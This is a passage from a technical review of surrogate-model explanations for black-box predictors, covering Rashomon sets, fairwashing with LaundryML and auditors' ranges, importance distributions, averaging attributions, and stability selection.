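Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep this information by plotting every good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each input. In the two-input example, the cloud is a thin strip from (3.30, 1.02) to (1.02, 3.30), and the two reliances always add up to between 3.96 and 4.32. The corner of the plot where both reliances are low is empty, which gives an invariant of the "A or B" kind: every faithful surrogate has a reliance of at least 1.9 on one input or the other. All the surrogates rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same order only if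 the whole cloud lies on one side of the diagonal, and here it crosses the diagonal.

Dong and Rudin plotted such clouds for models that predict whether 7,214 defendants in Broward County would reoffend within two years. They found some good logistic regressions that did not rely on race, others that did not rely on prior criminal history, and others that did not rely on age or gender. If a report gave a separate interval for reliance on each of these four inputs, every interval would extend down to no reliance, and a reader could easily conclude that none of the inputs matters much. But the cloud shows that models that relied less on criminal history had to rely more on race to stay equally accurate. Age did not make up for criminal history in this way.

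They present this as a correction to ProPublica, the news organisation that concluded COMPAS was racially biased because a linear model of its scores used race. Their objection to that inference is sound, since another model might fit the scores equally well without race. But their experiment doesn't establish that such a model exists, because their models predict reoffending rather than COMPAS scores.

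Clouds get hard to read as inputs are added. With six inputs the cloud has six dimensions, and Dong and Rudin look at it two inputs at a time, which can hide a trade-off among three. If three inputs are near-copies of one another, a surrogate can ignore any two of them as long as it uses the third. Every plot of two of these inputs then includes surrogates that ignore both, so none of the plots shows that a surrogate must use at least one of the three.

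Dong and Rudin also use clouds to choose a model. In a survey about coffee-shop coupons, they distrusted the answers about whether the driver had somewhere urgent to be, so they looked for the good model that relied on those answers least. Its reliance was 1.06, compared with 1.10 for the best-fitting model, and its loss was about 3% higher. Choosing a model this way is sensible when someone is about to deploy it, but makes no sense for surrogates of a network already in use, because picking a surrogate that ignores race doesn't stop the network from using race.

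### How a range exposes a hand-picked surrogate

A company might pick such a surrogate anyway and show it to an auditor. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and built a program, LaundryML, to demonstrate it. The program searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a black box. It scores each list with penalties for disagreement with the black box, length, and unfairness, defined as the gap between two groups in how often they get a given outcome, such as a prediction of high income.

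The black boxes in the main experiments were random forests. For each data set, the program produced 50 rule lists under each of 12 settings, and Aïvodji and colleagues picked the most faithful list that was at most half as unfair as the forest. On census records, the gap between men and women was 0.13 for the forest and 0.058 for the chosen list, which agreed with the forest on 91% of cases. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important input to the forest and the least important to the list. On reoffending records, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list agreed with the forest on only 75% of cases, which might well have made an auditor suspicious.

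Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) used four data sets and black boxes that included deep neural networks. The last column below gives the fidelity of logistic regressions with less than half the unfairness of the black box, across all the fairness measures the study used.

| Data set | People | Groups compared | Network's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | women and men | 0.16 | above 92% |
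| Bank Marketing | 41,175 | ages 30–60 and others | 0.09 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | African-American and Caucasian | 0.28 | above 81% |
| Default Credit | 29,986 | women and men | 0.03 | above 90% |

High fidelity offers little protection because a surrogate's few disagreements with the network can all fall in one group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on a share $F$ of cases, and the smaller group makes up a share $p$ of the people. If every disagreement falls in the smaller group and goes in the same direction, that group's rate changes by $(1-F)/p$. If the gap is 0.16 and the smaller group makes up a third of the people, a surrogate can erase the gap while agreeing with the network on nearly 95% of cases.

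Checking fidelity on new people doesn't help much either. Aïvodji and colleagues found that the flattering surrogates were about as faithful, and about as fair, on people the company had not used to build them. The surrogates also carried over to other black boxes. One surrogate that agreed with a neural network on 95% of cases agreed with three other models on 93% to 95%.

Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among equally faithful surrogates. They fix a level of fidelity, which they varied from 70% to 98%, and search for the least and most unfair surrogates that reach it. For logistic regressions, the range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income. Suppose a company presents a surrogate with an unfairness gap of 0.05, and an auditor finds that equally faithful surrogates have gaps from 0.05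 to 0.20. The company's surrogate is then the most flattering one available, so it is no evidence that the network is fair. This doesn't prove bad faith, since an honest fitting procedure could have produced the same surrogate.

However, the auditor needs the network's decisions for a set of people to calculate this range, and anyone who has those decisions and knows each person's demographic group can calculate the network's own gap without a surrogate. The range therefore seems more useful for claims that can't be checked so directly, such as the reasons given to a rejected applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the other group would also have secured it. Aïvodji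 and colleagues showed in 2019 how much freedom there is to choose a favourable explanation. For every rejected woman they examined in the census data, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same decision as the forest and had no gap between men and women with similar records. An applicant who received the full range of faithful explanations would at least learn that some were less flattering to the bank.

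### When a wide range helps a decision

A wide range can still settle a question if every value in it leads to the same action. Suppose a court would accept a scoring tool whose loss rises by up to 100% when race and sex are shuffled. The range of 1.00 to 1.56 then settles the question, if Fisher and colleagues' assumption holds. If the court allows no reliance at all, the same range does not settle it, and the court needs better evidence about COMPAS. Reporting a wide range can also keep people from putting too much trust in a single number, such as 1.09.

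A range is least helpful when its ends come from unusual surrogates or when few or no surrogates fall near its middle. In *CASHomon Sets*, most trees rated one feature's importance near zero or near one, so an interval from zero to one would suggest that intermediate values were just as plausible. For these reasons, some researchers report the whole distribution.

### From a range to a distribution

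Ranges can be unstable too. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated data set of 124 observations, picking observations at random and allowing repeats. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand across these samples. One variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good trees did not rely on it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, so every good tree relied on it.

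Their method deals with both kinds of variation, across models and across resamples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the data.
2. Find every model whose loss on that sample is within the tolerance of the best.
3. Calculate the variable's importance in each of these models, and record what share of the models has an importance of at most $k$, for every value of $k$.
4. Repeat for many bootstrap samples and average the shares.
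5. Use the averaged curve to read off a median, an interval, or the probability that the importance exceeds zero.

In symbols, if $R_b$ is the Rashomon set for bootstrap sample $b$, $\phi_j(g)$ is the importance of variable $j$ in model $g$, and there are $B$ samples, the estimated curve is

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|\{g \in R_b : \phi_j(g) \le k\}|}{|R_b|}.$$

Donnelly and colleagues prove that with $B \ge \ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$ samples, this estimate is within $t$ of its limit at any given $k$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $t = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 738 samples are enough.

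The method did well in simulations with a known data-generating process. Intervals calculated from one data set contained a variable's importance to the true process in 95% of checks on new data, while each of the rival methods missed at least one variable almost completely. The proof that the distribution approaches the true one assumes that models with nearly the right loss also have nearly the right importance. Correlated inputs make that assumption harder to satisfy. In the two-input example, a surrogate with a mismatch of only 0.018 can have half the true reliance on $x_1$, or about two-thirds more than the true reliance.

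They then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells, using 14,614 cells and 100 candidate variables. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero. The plain range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, which means that in each of those samples at least one good tree did not rely on the gene. The result therefore can't be strong evidence that good models need LINC00486, although Donnelly and colleagues treat it that way. It is a good reason to study LINC00486 before other genes. Follow-up experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor, so a ranked list of leads is valuable even if some of them turn out to be wrong.

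For surrogates of a fixed network, the bootstrap layer matters mainly when the analyst can't query the network for more outputs, as with COMPAS. Resampling also can't replace the search in step 2. Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, fitted a random forest to each of 100 bootstrap samples of survey data and called the result a Rashomon set, without limiting the loss. Their bands measure how much the fitted forest changes when the data change. For the noiseless network $x_1 + x_2$, such a band would have zero width because every refit returns the same weights.

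### Where the weights come from

Computing a probability such as 78.4% requires weighting the models, whereas reporting an interval or a cloud does not. Donnelly and colleagues weight every tree in a Rashomon set equally. Suppose one faithful tree relies on income, and 99 others rely on debt and differ only in a branch that hardly any applicant reaches. Equal weighting gives debt 99% of the weight, although the 100 trees offer essentially two explanations. Each bootstrap sample's Rashomon set also carries the same total weight, so a tree in a set of ten counts a thousand times as much as a tree in a set of ten thousand.

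For families with continuous weights, such as linear models, Donnelly and colleagues replace the count with a volume, which depends on how the analyst writes the model down. Suppose the faithful surrogates of a lending network raise the score by 1 to 4 points per extra $1,000 of income. If all values in that range get equal weight, the probability that the effect exceeds 2 points is two-thirds. The analyst could also describe the same surrogates by the extra income needed to gain one point, which ranges from $250 to $1,000. An effect above 2 points then means less than $500 per point, and weighting these values equally gives it a probability of one-third.

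Sampling models also implicitly gives some more weight than others. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* compares pools of 100 networks, each pool varying only one source of randomness. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer good networks, with more disagreement among their predictions, than varying the order of the training data or which units were randomly switched off during training. A histogram of explanations would therefore depend on which kind of randomness the researcher varied.

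Weights do make sense when a real process draws the models. A bank that retrains its network every month from a random start can fairly estimate the chance that the next network will rely heavily on age from the share of retrained networks that do. But no such process draws surrogates for a network that is already running. Even if that network is in the Rashomon set, the share of surrogates that rely on income is the probability that the network does only if the analyst has reason to think each surrogate is equally likely to be the right one.

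Weighting can also hide the surrogates that an auditor most needs to see. Cavus and colleagues cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of their values, a common practice. A company searching for a flattering surrogate can choose one that random sampling would almost never produce, and a band trimmed this way could easily leave it out.

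## The case for averaging over surrogates, and when the average describes none of them

Averaging the faithful surrogates produces a single set of attributions, which helps a loan officer who has to tell a rejected applicant what lowered the score and can't do much with a range or a histogram. The average also tends to predict well, because errors the surrogates don't share partly cancel out. But when the surrogates contradict one another, the average may not describe any of them.

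### Why averages predict well

Take $K$ surrogates $g_1, \dots, g_K$ of a network $f$, and let $\bar g$ be the average of their outputs. Each surrogate's error splits into a part they all share, $\bar g - f$, and a part of its own, $g_k - \bar g$. The second part averages to zero over the surrogates, so squaring and averaging gives

$$M(\bar g) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k M(g_k) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[(g_k(x) - \bar g(x))^2\big].$$

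The last term measures how much the surrogates disagree, and it can't be negative. The mean squared mismatch of the average surrogate is therefore never larger than the mean of the individual surrogates' mismatches, and this gap grows as they disagree more. In the running example, the surrogates (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3) each have a mismatch of 0.018. Their disagreement term is also 0.018, so the average has a mismatch of zero. In Laberge and colleagues' toy problem, the average of the five networks had an error of 0.42, while the individual errors ran from 0.47 to 0.62.

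But the average can be worse than its best member, as when a perfect surrogate is averaged with a poor one. For this reason, Cavus and colleagues argue that people who combine explanations should include only models that perform well. If every surrogate is within the tolerance, the formula guarantees that the average is too.

That guarantee depends on measuring fidelity by squared mismatch. It can fail if an analyst instead measures fidelity as the share of cases on which a surrogate and the network agree, and combines three surrogates by majority vote. For example, if 15% of the cases fall into three equal groups and each surrogate is wrong only on a different pair of groups, each surrogate is wrong on 10% of cases. The vote is wrong on all 15%, because two of the three surrogates are wrong on every case in those groups.

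### Averaging the models or averaging the ranks

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the averaged model. In their motivating case, a motor insurance analyst had several equally accurate models of which customers would make a claim. The analyst discarded the models that used past driving history because some of their attributions looked wrong, and deployed one that did not use driving history. The deployed model rated more new customers as low risk, and the analyst withdrew it early. Shaikhina and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in choosing a model because its explanation looks sensible, and averaging avoids that choice.

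The Shapley values of an averaged model provably equal the average of its members' Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between the model's output with that input at its actual value and its output with that input at a reference value. Averaging the models averages each of these outputs, and therefore the weighted sum. In ensembles of 10 to 100 small neural networks, the two calculations agreed to five decimal places.

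Shaikhina and colleagues report each average attribution together with its variance across models. On census records, the variance of exact Shapley values was more than five times as large for cases where the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly. They advise against using feature importance at all for such cases.

In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) average ranks instead. They use LIME, which fits a linear surrogate to a classifier's behaviour around a single input. For an image divided into eight regions, they fit a hundred or more surrogates, each to a different sample of altered copies of the image. Each surrogate ranks the regions by their coefficients, and the explanation is each region's mean rank.

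To show how far the surrogates agree, Schulz and colleagues add an ordinal consensus score. If there are $m$ ranks and $F_r$ is the share of surrogates that give a region rank $r$ or lower, the score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{r=1}^{m-1}\min(F_r,\, 1-F_r).$$

The agreement score for a region is 1 when all the surrogates give it the same rank, and 0 when half rank it first and half rank it last. If the ranks are spread evenly, the score is around 0.5. Schulz and colleagues found that fitting each surrogate to more altered copies raised the agreement. Fitting more surrogates did not, but it made the estimate of agreement steadier.

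Two regions can both score high even when the surrogates are evenly split over which matters more, the question a reader is most likely to ask. Suppose half the surrogates rank region A first and region B second, and the other half reverse them. Only one of the seven terms in the sum is above zero, so both regions score 0.86. Laberge and colleagues describe a similar problem with their five networks. The two disputed inputs both scored 0.87, and the network that reversed their order was the second most accurate of the five.

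### When the average is itself a faithful surrogate

A surrogate family is convex if mixing any two members, in any proportions, gives another member. Weighted sums form a convex family because averaging two of them averages their weights. Additive models built from fixed pieces do too. If the mismatch is also convex, as the mean squared mismatch is, then averaging surrogates that are within the tolerance gives one that is also within it, so the average is in the Rashomon set.

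The case for averaging is strongest when the average is itself a faithful surrogate. The analyst is then reporting a model that satisfies every invariant, and its Shapley values are the averages of the other surrogates' Shapley values. The explanation is therefore coherent, though it may have other faults.

Even in a convex family, this works only for measures that are linear in the model. Reliance, the rise in loss when an input is shuffled, is not linear. In the running example, the two lopsided surrogates' reliances average 2.16 for each input, but no weighted sum of the two inputs, faithful or not, has a reliance of 2.16 on both. The reliance on $x_1$ is $w_1(3.8 - 1.8w_2)$, and the formula for $x_2$ is the same with the weights swapped. The two reliances are equal only if the weights are equal, and then they cannot exceed about 2.01. To get reliances that a single model has, an analyst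 should average the surrogates first and then measure the reliance of the result, which is 2.00 on each input.

The average of the surrogates' signed attributions matches the attribution of the averaged model, but opposite signs can cancel and hide an input's influence. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) notes this weakness in its own method. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation, but the result no longer matches the averaged model's attribution.

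### When no surrogate resembles the average

The set of small decision trees is not convex, because the average of two one-split trees generally needs two splits. Suppose a lending network scores applicants from 0 to 10, and its inputs include whether the applicant has a permanent job and whether they have an employer pension. Half of all applicants have a permanent job, half have an employer pension, and the two answers match for 99% of applicants. Half the faithful trees test only the job, and half test only the pension. Every tree outputs 10 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

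An applicant with both a job and a pension scores 5 points above average. The trees that test the job attribute all 5 points to the job, and the others attribute all 5 to the pension. The average attributes 2.5 points to each, although no tree splits the points between them. Every tree uses the job or the pension, but the average suggests that the two matter equally.

For an applicant with a job but no pension, the averaged model outputs 5, which no individual tree does. The right answer is 10 if the network uses only the job and 0 if it uses only the pension. Someone who thinks these two cases equally likely still minimizes expected squared error by forecasting 5. But the network might instead add 5 points for each input, and then the average would be exactly right. Both kinds of tree have an R² of at least 0.96 in all three cases, so the average looks the same whichever of these networks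 the bank is running.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, defend averaging for a different purpose, to describe what a training procedure tends to produce. They prove that if good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no fixed ranking can both match every model and decide every pair. Any ranking that decides the pair has to put one input first, which contradicts the models that put the other first. They propose retraining the model many times with different random seeds and averaging the sizes of the Shapley values. Exact ties almost never occur in a finite average, so they treat two inputs as tied if the average difference between them is less than 1.96 standard errors.

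In simulations with correlated inputs, retraining a single model reversed the order of two related inputs 16% to 19% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3% to 4%. Abstaining from ranking two inputs when their confidence intervals overlapped reduced it to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but this method ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs, while the average ranked all 40.

The closer two inputs' attributions are on average, the more models must be averaged to rank them correctly. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two attributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, getting the order right 95% of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. That is 11 models when $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, and about 120 for the least stable pair in a breast cancer data set. When $\Delta$ is zero, no number of models is enough, and the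 correct conclusion about the training procedure is that the two inputs tie.

The average may be wrong about a particular network. Five interchangeable inputs can be ranked in 120 different orders, and the average discards whichever order that network has. Caraker and colleagues point out that retraining would probably change this order, but for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting that model's own attributions with a warning that they are unstable.

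### Majority votes that contradict each other

Claims about structure have no obvious average, so an analyst might put them to a vote. Suppose three equally faithful surrogates use inputs A and B as follows:

| | Uses A | Uses B | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Surrogate 2 | yes | no | no |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority verdicts are that the network uses A, that it uses B, and that it doesn't use both. These verdicts can't all be true, even though each surrogate is consistent.

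List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, study the same pattern among people. In one of their examples, three judges decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. A majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

They prove that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. No rule can handle every possible combination of consistent voters, count all voters equally, treat all statements alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of verdicts that includes everything the verdicts imply. In the table, "uses A", "uses B" and "doesn't use both" have two supporters each, so an even-handed rule has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three,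 it has to accept "uses both", because it must decide every question. But "uses both" implies "uses A", which the rule has rejected.

List and Pettit then consider which requirement to give up. Requiring unanimity, which is the same as the consensus rule, means giving up completeness. They doubt that many groups could work this way, because a committee that acts only when everyone agrees would rarely act. This is less of a problem for an analyst who is free to leave questions open.

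A threshold short of unanimity also prevents contradictions if it is high enough. With $k$ statements to decide, the analyst accepts only those that more than $(k-1)/k$ of the surrogates support. Each accepted statement is then false for fewer than $1/k$ of the surrogates, so even if all $k$ are accepted, at least one surrogate satisfies them all. But the threshold rises quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs give 190 pairs to compare, which puts the threshold above 99.4%.

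Majority voting is safe if the surrogates can be ordered so that, for every statement, the ones that satisfy it are all at one end. For example, suppose there are five trees of increasing size, and each uses all the inputs of the smaller ones plus some more. If the statements are about whether a tree uses a particular input, the trees that satisfy each one are all at the larger end. The majority verdicts then match those of the middle tree, so the analyst might as well report that tree.

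Someone who prefers averages can fairly reply that the theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements. List and Pettit set degrees of belief aside, and the shares in the table don't conflict. Two-thirds of the surrogates use A, two-thirds use B and one-third use both, so all of them use at least one. The contradiction appears only when the analyst concludes that whatever is true of more than half the surrogates is true of the network.

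### Which questions an average can answer

An average that describes none of the surrogates can still be useful for predicting the network's output on ordinary inputs, because averaging helps keep the mismatch between prediction and output small. But the average can't show whether the lending network uses the job, the pension or both, or what happens to an applicant who has only one of them.

Sometimes the analyst can test the average against the network. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Mondorf and colleagues combined several methods for finding circuits in language models. Each method scores the connections between a network's components, and the highest-scoring connections form the proposed circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes their most successful version as an unweighted average of four sets of scores, which beat the baseline and their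 simpler combinations. The average only yields a new candidate circuit, and the benchmark then measures how well that circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, so the average doesn't need to describe any of the four methods' circuits here.

Averaging surrogates can improve predictions but make them slower to explain. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that the average of 60 networks predicted people's ratings of image authenticity better than any single network did. Explaining the averaged model's output for one image took several hours, because every altered copy of the image had to go through all 60 networks. The researchers tried LIME as a faster substitute and concluded that it was not a viable surrogate for the ensemble.

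The average is least misleading when the models being averaged already agree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit-risk ensemble and found that its component models largely agreed on the main inputs. They disagreed mostly about rare categories, such as loans to start a business, where the standard deviation of the importance across models was 83% of its mean. An applicant in such a category could therefore get an averaged explanation that fits few of the models. The rankings also depended on the attribution method, and the input that LIME ranked first was only eleventh by Shapley values.

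## The case for keeping what recurs under resampling

An analyst who doesn't trust a single fit can refit the surrogate many times, on different samples of the network's outputs, and report only the findings that recur. This produces plain claims, such as "the surrogate uses income", rather than the blend that averaging produces. It is also much easier than applying the consensus rule, because the analyst only has to examine the surrogates that the fitting procedure returns. Statisticians have long chosen variables from noisy data this way, and they can prove limits on how many wrong choices to expect. But a finding can recur in every run and still be false of other surrogates that match the network about as well.

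### Stability selection

Suppose a biologist has measured thousands of genes in about a hundred bacterial samples and wants to know which genes affect vitamin production. A common tool is the lasso, which predicts production from a weighted sum of the gene measurements. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, and the lasso selects the genes whose weights are not zero. With so many genes and so few samples, slightly different data can lead to quite a different selection.

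Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a remedy that works with the lasso or any other selection procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the data.
2. Run the procedure on that half and record which variables it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each variable, calculate the share of halves from which the procedure selected it.
5. Keep the variables whose share reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

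One test of this used data on 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. To make wrong selections identifiable, the test kept six genes, picked at random from the 200 most strongly associated with vitamin production, and shuffled the values of all the others across samples so that they could no longer predict production. With its penalty set by cross-validation, a standard method, the lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Ranking the genes by how often the lasso selected them across resamples put four of the six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one. A variant that also changed each gene's penalty at random from run to run put all six ahead.

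### How many false selections to expect

Let $p$ be the number of variables, $q$ the average number that the procedure selects from a half-sample, and $V$ the number of irrelevant variables that survive the threshold. For thresholds above one half, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

With 1,000 variables, 30 selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $900/(0.8 \times 1000) = 1.125$, so the method keeps at most about one irrelevant variable on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the bound to 4.5.

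The proof compares pairs of halves that have no samples in common. Suppose the procedure has a 3% chance ($q/p$) of selecting an irrelevant variable from one half. The two halves are independent, so the chance that it selects the variable from both is 0.0009. To reach the threshold, the variable must be selected from at least 90% of the halves. At most 20% of the pairs can then include a half that misses it, so it is selected from both halves in at least 80% of the pairs. Since that share averages 0.0009, the probability that it reaches 0.8 is at most $0.0009/0.8 = 0.001125$. Adding this up over a thousand such variables gives the bound of 1.125.

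The figure of 3% assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, which is a mild requirement. It also assumes that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which implies that the procedure is no more likely to select one of them than another. This second assumption can easily fail if some irrelevant variables are correlated with relevant ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that it is stronger than one would wish, although the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

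Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing what the bound counts. They draw the halves in complementary pairs, and their result holds for any selection procedure and any number of pairs, even one. It limits how many variables with a low selection probability survive, whether or not those variables are irrelevant. For example, if a procedure selects 50 of 1,000 variables and the threshold is 0.6, the average number of survivors with a below-average selection probability is at most a quarter of the number of such variables that a single run on half the data would select. Under a further assumption about the shape of a distribution, the bound of 1.125 falls to about 0.39 with 50 pairs. An irrelevant variable can have a high selection probability, so without the two original assumptions the guarantee only concerns what the procedure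 tends to select.

The bound is also useful only when there are many candidates. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies complementary pairs to features of nucleotide sequences, notes that with around ten candidates the bound can exceed the number of candidates. Surrogates that people can read often have about that many inputs. With seven inputs, four selections per half-sample and a threshold of 0.6, the bound is more than eleven false selections, although at most seven are possible.

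### Refitting until the same tree comes back

When the target is a network, each data point is a query, made up of an input and the network's output. The analyst can therefore draw a fresh sample for every run, as large as the budget allows, instead of reusing halves of one data set. This allows the more ambitious goal of collecting enough queries that nearly every run returns the same surrogate.

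Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, aim to make decision trees fitted to a black box reproducible. They argue that a tree that replaces the black box explains its own predictions, even if its structure arose partly by chance. But if people want the tree to explain the black box, they should be able to get the same tree when they repeat the fitting.

Trees are especially unstable, because a different first split changes everything below it. Zhou and colleagues therefore test each split before making it:

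1. Generate queries that reach the current node, and score the candidate splits on them.
2. For each rival of the leading split, estimate the probability that a fresh sample of the same size would put the rival ahead.
3. Add up these probabilities. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that a fresh sample would lead to a different split.
4. If the sum is too high, generate more queries and test again. On reaching a cap, accept the leading split anyway.

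In a simulation, 100 five-layer trees built from the same random forest all had the same structure when each split was capped at a million queries. The method was also used to shorten an 88-question screening test for depression. With a cap of 500,000 queries, 86 of 100 runs gave the same tree, in which a patient answers at most five questions.

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) extended the idea to any kind of surrogate. Their method collects many candidates and groups those with the same structure, which for trees means the same inputs at the same splits, even if the cut-off values differ. It then compares the best candidate from each group. If it estimates a more than 5% chance that another structure would come out best on a fresh sample, it enlarges the sample and starts again, up to a limit of 100,000 queries. They ran it 100 times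 on each of two medical data sets, with trees, lists of if-then rules and short formulas as surrogates.

| Data | Surrogate | Commonest structure, 1,000 queries | Commonest structure, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | formula | 48% | 95% |
| Mammography | tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography | rule list | 21% | 94% |
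| Mammography | formula | 66% | 83% |

The black box was a random forest each time, but nothing in the method depends on that.

The rule lists for mammography show that simply choosing the most frequent result can mislead. At 1,000 queries, the most common list appeared in 21% of runs and another in 19%. After stabilisation, the second list appeared in 94% of runs and the first in only 1%. An analyst who had refitted at 1,000 queries and reported the most frequent result would have chosen a list that rarely appears with larger samples.

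Stabilisation seemed to achieve nothing on the breast cancer data when Zhou, Xu and Hooker allowed trees seven levels deep instead of three. Many of the deeper trees performed about equally well, and telling them apart would have taken more queries than the researchers could make. The older split-by-split method did badly on these data even at three levels, where its most common structure appeared in only 14% of runs.

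Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, criticise that older work for not establishing when splits become stable. They prove that if there is a unique best split, the chosen split converges on it as the sample grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The earlier network, which outputs 1 only when two yes-or-no inputs are both "yes", has no unique best first split if the inputs are independent and each is "yes" half the time. Each input will therefore come first in about half the runs, however large the sample.

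### A reproducible surrogate can have faithful rivals

How many queries it takes to get the same surrogate again depends on how far ahead it is. Let $d$ be the gap in average loss between the best surrogate and the runner-up, and $\sigma^2$ the variance, from one query to the next, of the difference between their losses. The gap measured on $n$ queries has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and comparing it with the gap in a second independent sample doubles that. For the measured gap to be large enough that a fresh sample would probably preserve the order, Zhou, Xu and Hooker require

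$$n > \frac{2Z^2\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $Z$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of reversal. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.04 and the gap is 0.001, this takes about 216,000 queries. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

With that many queries per run, the best surrogate would win in at least 95% of runs, and most people would call the result reproducible. But the runner-up's loss is still only 0.001 higher. If the two losses are 0.050 and 0.051, a tolerance of 0.06 admits both surrogates. More queries would push the best surrogate's share of wins towards 100%, but the runner-up would stay in the Rashomon set because its true loss doesn't depend on the number of queries. The share of wins therefore measures the size of the lead relative to the query budget, not how many other surrogates are faithful enough or what they have in common.

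Someone who looks only at the most common breast cancer tree can miss an alternative that is almost as faithful. After stabilisation, 94 of the 100 trees tested the "worst" (most extreme) radius of the cell nuclei first, and the other six tested the worst perimeter first. These inputs carry nearly the same information, because the perimeter of a round nucleus is its radius times $2\pi$. The trees that start with perimeter must match the forest almost as well, or they would hardly have been chosen in six runs with such large samples. A reader who never saw them might conclude that the forest relies mainly on radius.

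Refitting is still useful for rejecting claims, because one faithful surrogate can refute an invariant. Small samples are better for this because the fits vary more, although the analyst should check on a large sample that each surrogate is faithful enough. At 1,000 queries, the breast cancer runs returned many different trees, and any that passed this check would show more of the Rashomon set than the single tree favoured by stabilising the procedure. The same caution applies when researchers test whether a sparse autoencoder's features reappear under a new random seed.

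### When near-copies split the vote

Resampling can also err in the opposite direction, by discarding inputs that matter. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for a simple case in which an outcome depends on a hidden quantity $Z$ and, slightly less, on a measured variable $X_3$. Two other measured variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal $Z$ plus a little noise, so they are nearly identical.

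When the lasso is run on many half-samples and selects two variables each time, it usually starts with $X_1$ or $X_2$, whichever tracks the outcome better in that half. Once one of them is in, the other adds almost nothing, so the next variable is $X_3$. Faletto and Bien show that as the sample grows and the copies become more alike, the lasso selects each copy about half the time and $X_3$ nearly every time. A threshold of 0.6 or more then keeps $X_3$ and drops both copies, although either copy alone predicts the outcome better than $X_3$.

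The problem gets worse with more copies. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of 100 variables, including ten near-copies of a hidden quantity and ten weaker variables that also affected the outcome. Any of the copies would have been the best single variable for prediction, but many of the weaker variables were selected more often. For most model sizes, models built from these selection frequencies predicted worse than the plain lasso.

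This would only be a nuisance if readers treated the omitted inputs as undecided, but a list of selected inputs can easily lead them to assume that the rest are uninformative. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes that exclusion by stability selection does not mean a feature is uninformative.

Someone who can query a network freely can partly avoid this problem. In Faletto and Bien's proof, the copies become more alike as the sample grows. If the correlation stayed fixed, a large enough sample should eventually let the lasso select both copies, as long as its penalty allows it. More queries don't help when the surrogate can include only one. In the lending network that adds 5 points for a permanent job and 5 for an employer pension, for example, the two answers nearly always match. A tree with a single split can use only one of them, and it will use each in about half the runs, no matter how many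 queries the analyst makes. A threshold of 0.6 then drops both, even though every applicant's score depends entirely on them. Under the consensus rule, the analyst could still conclude that the network uses at least one of them.

### Remedies for split votes

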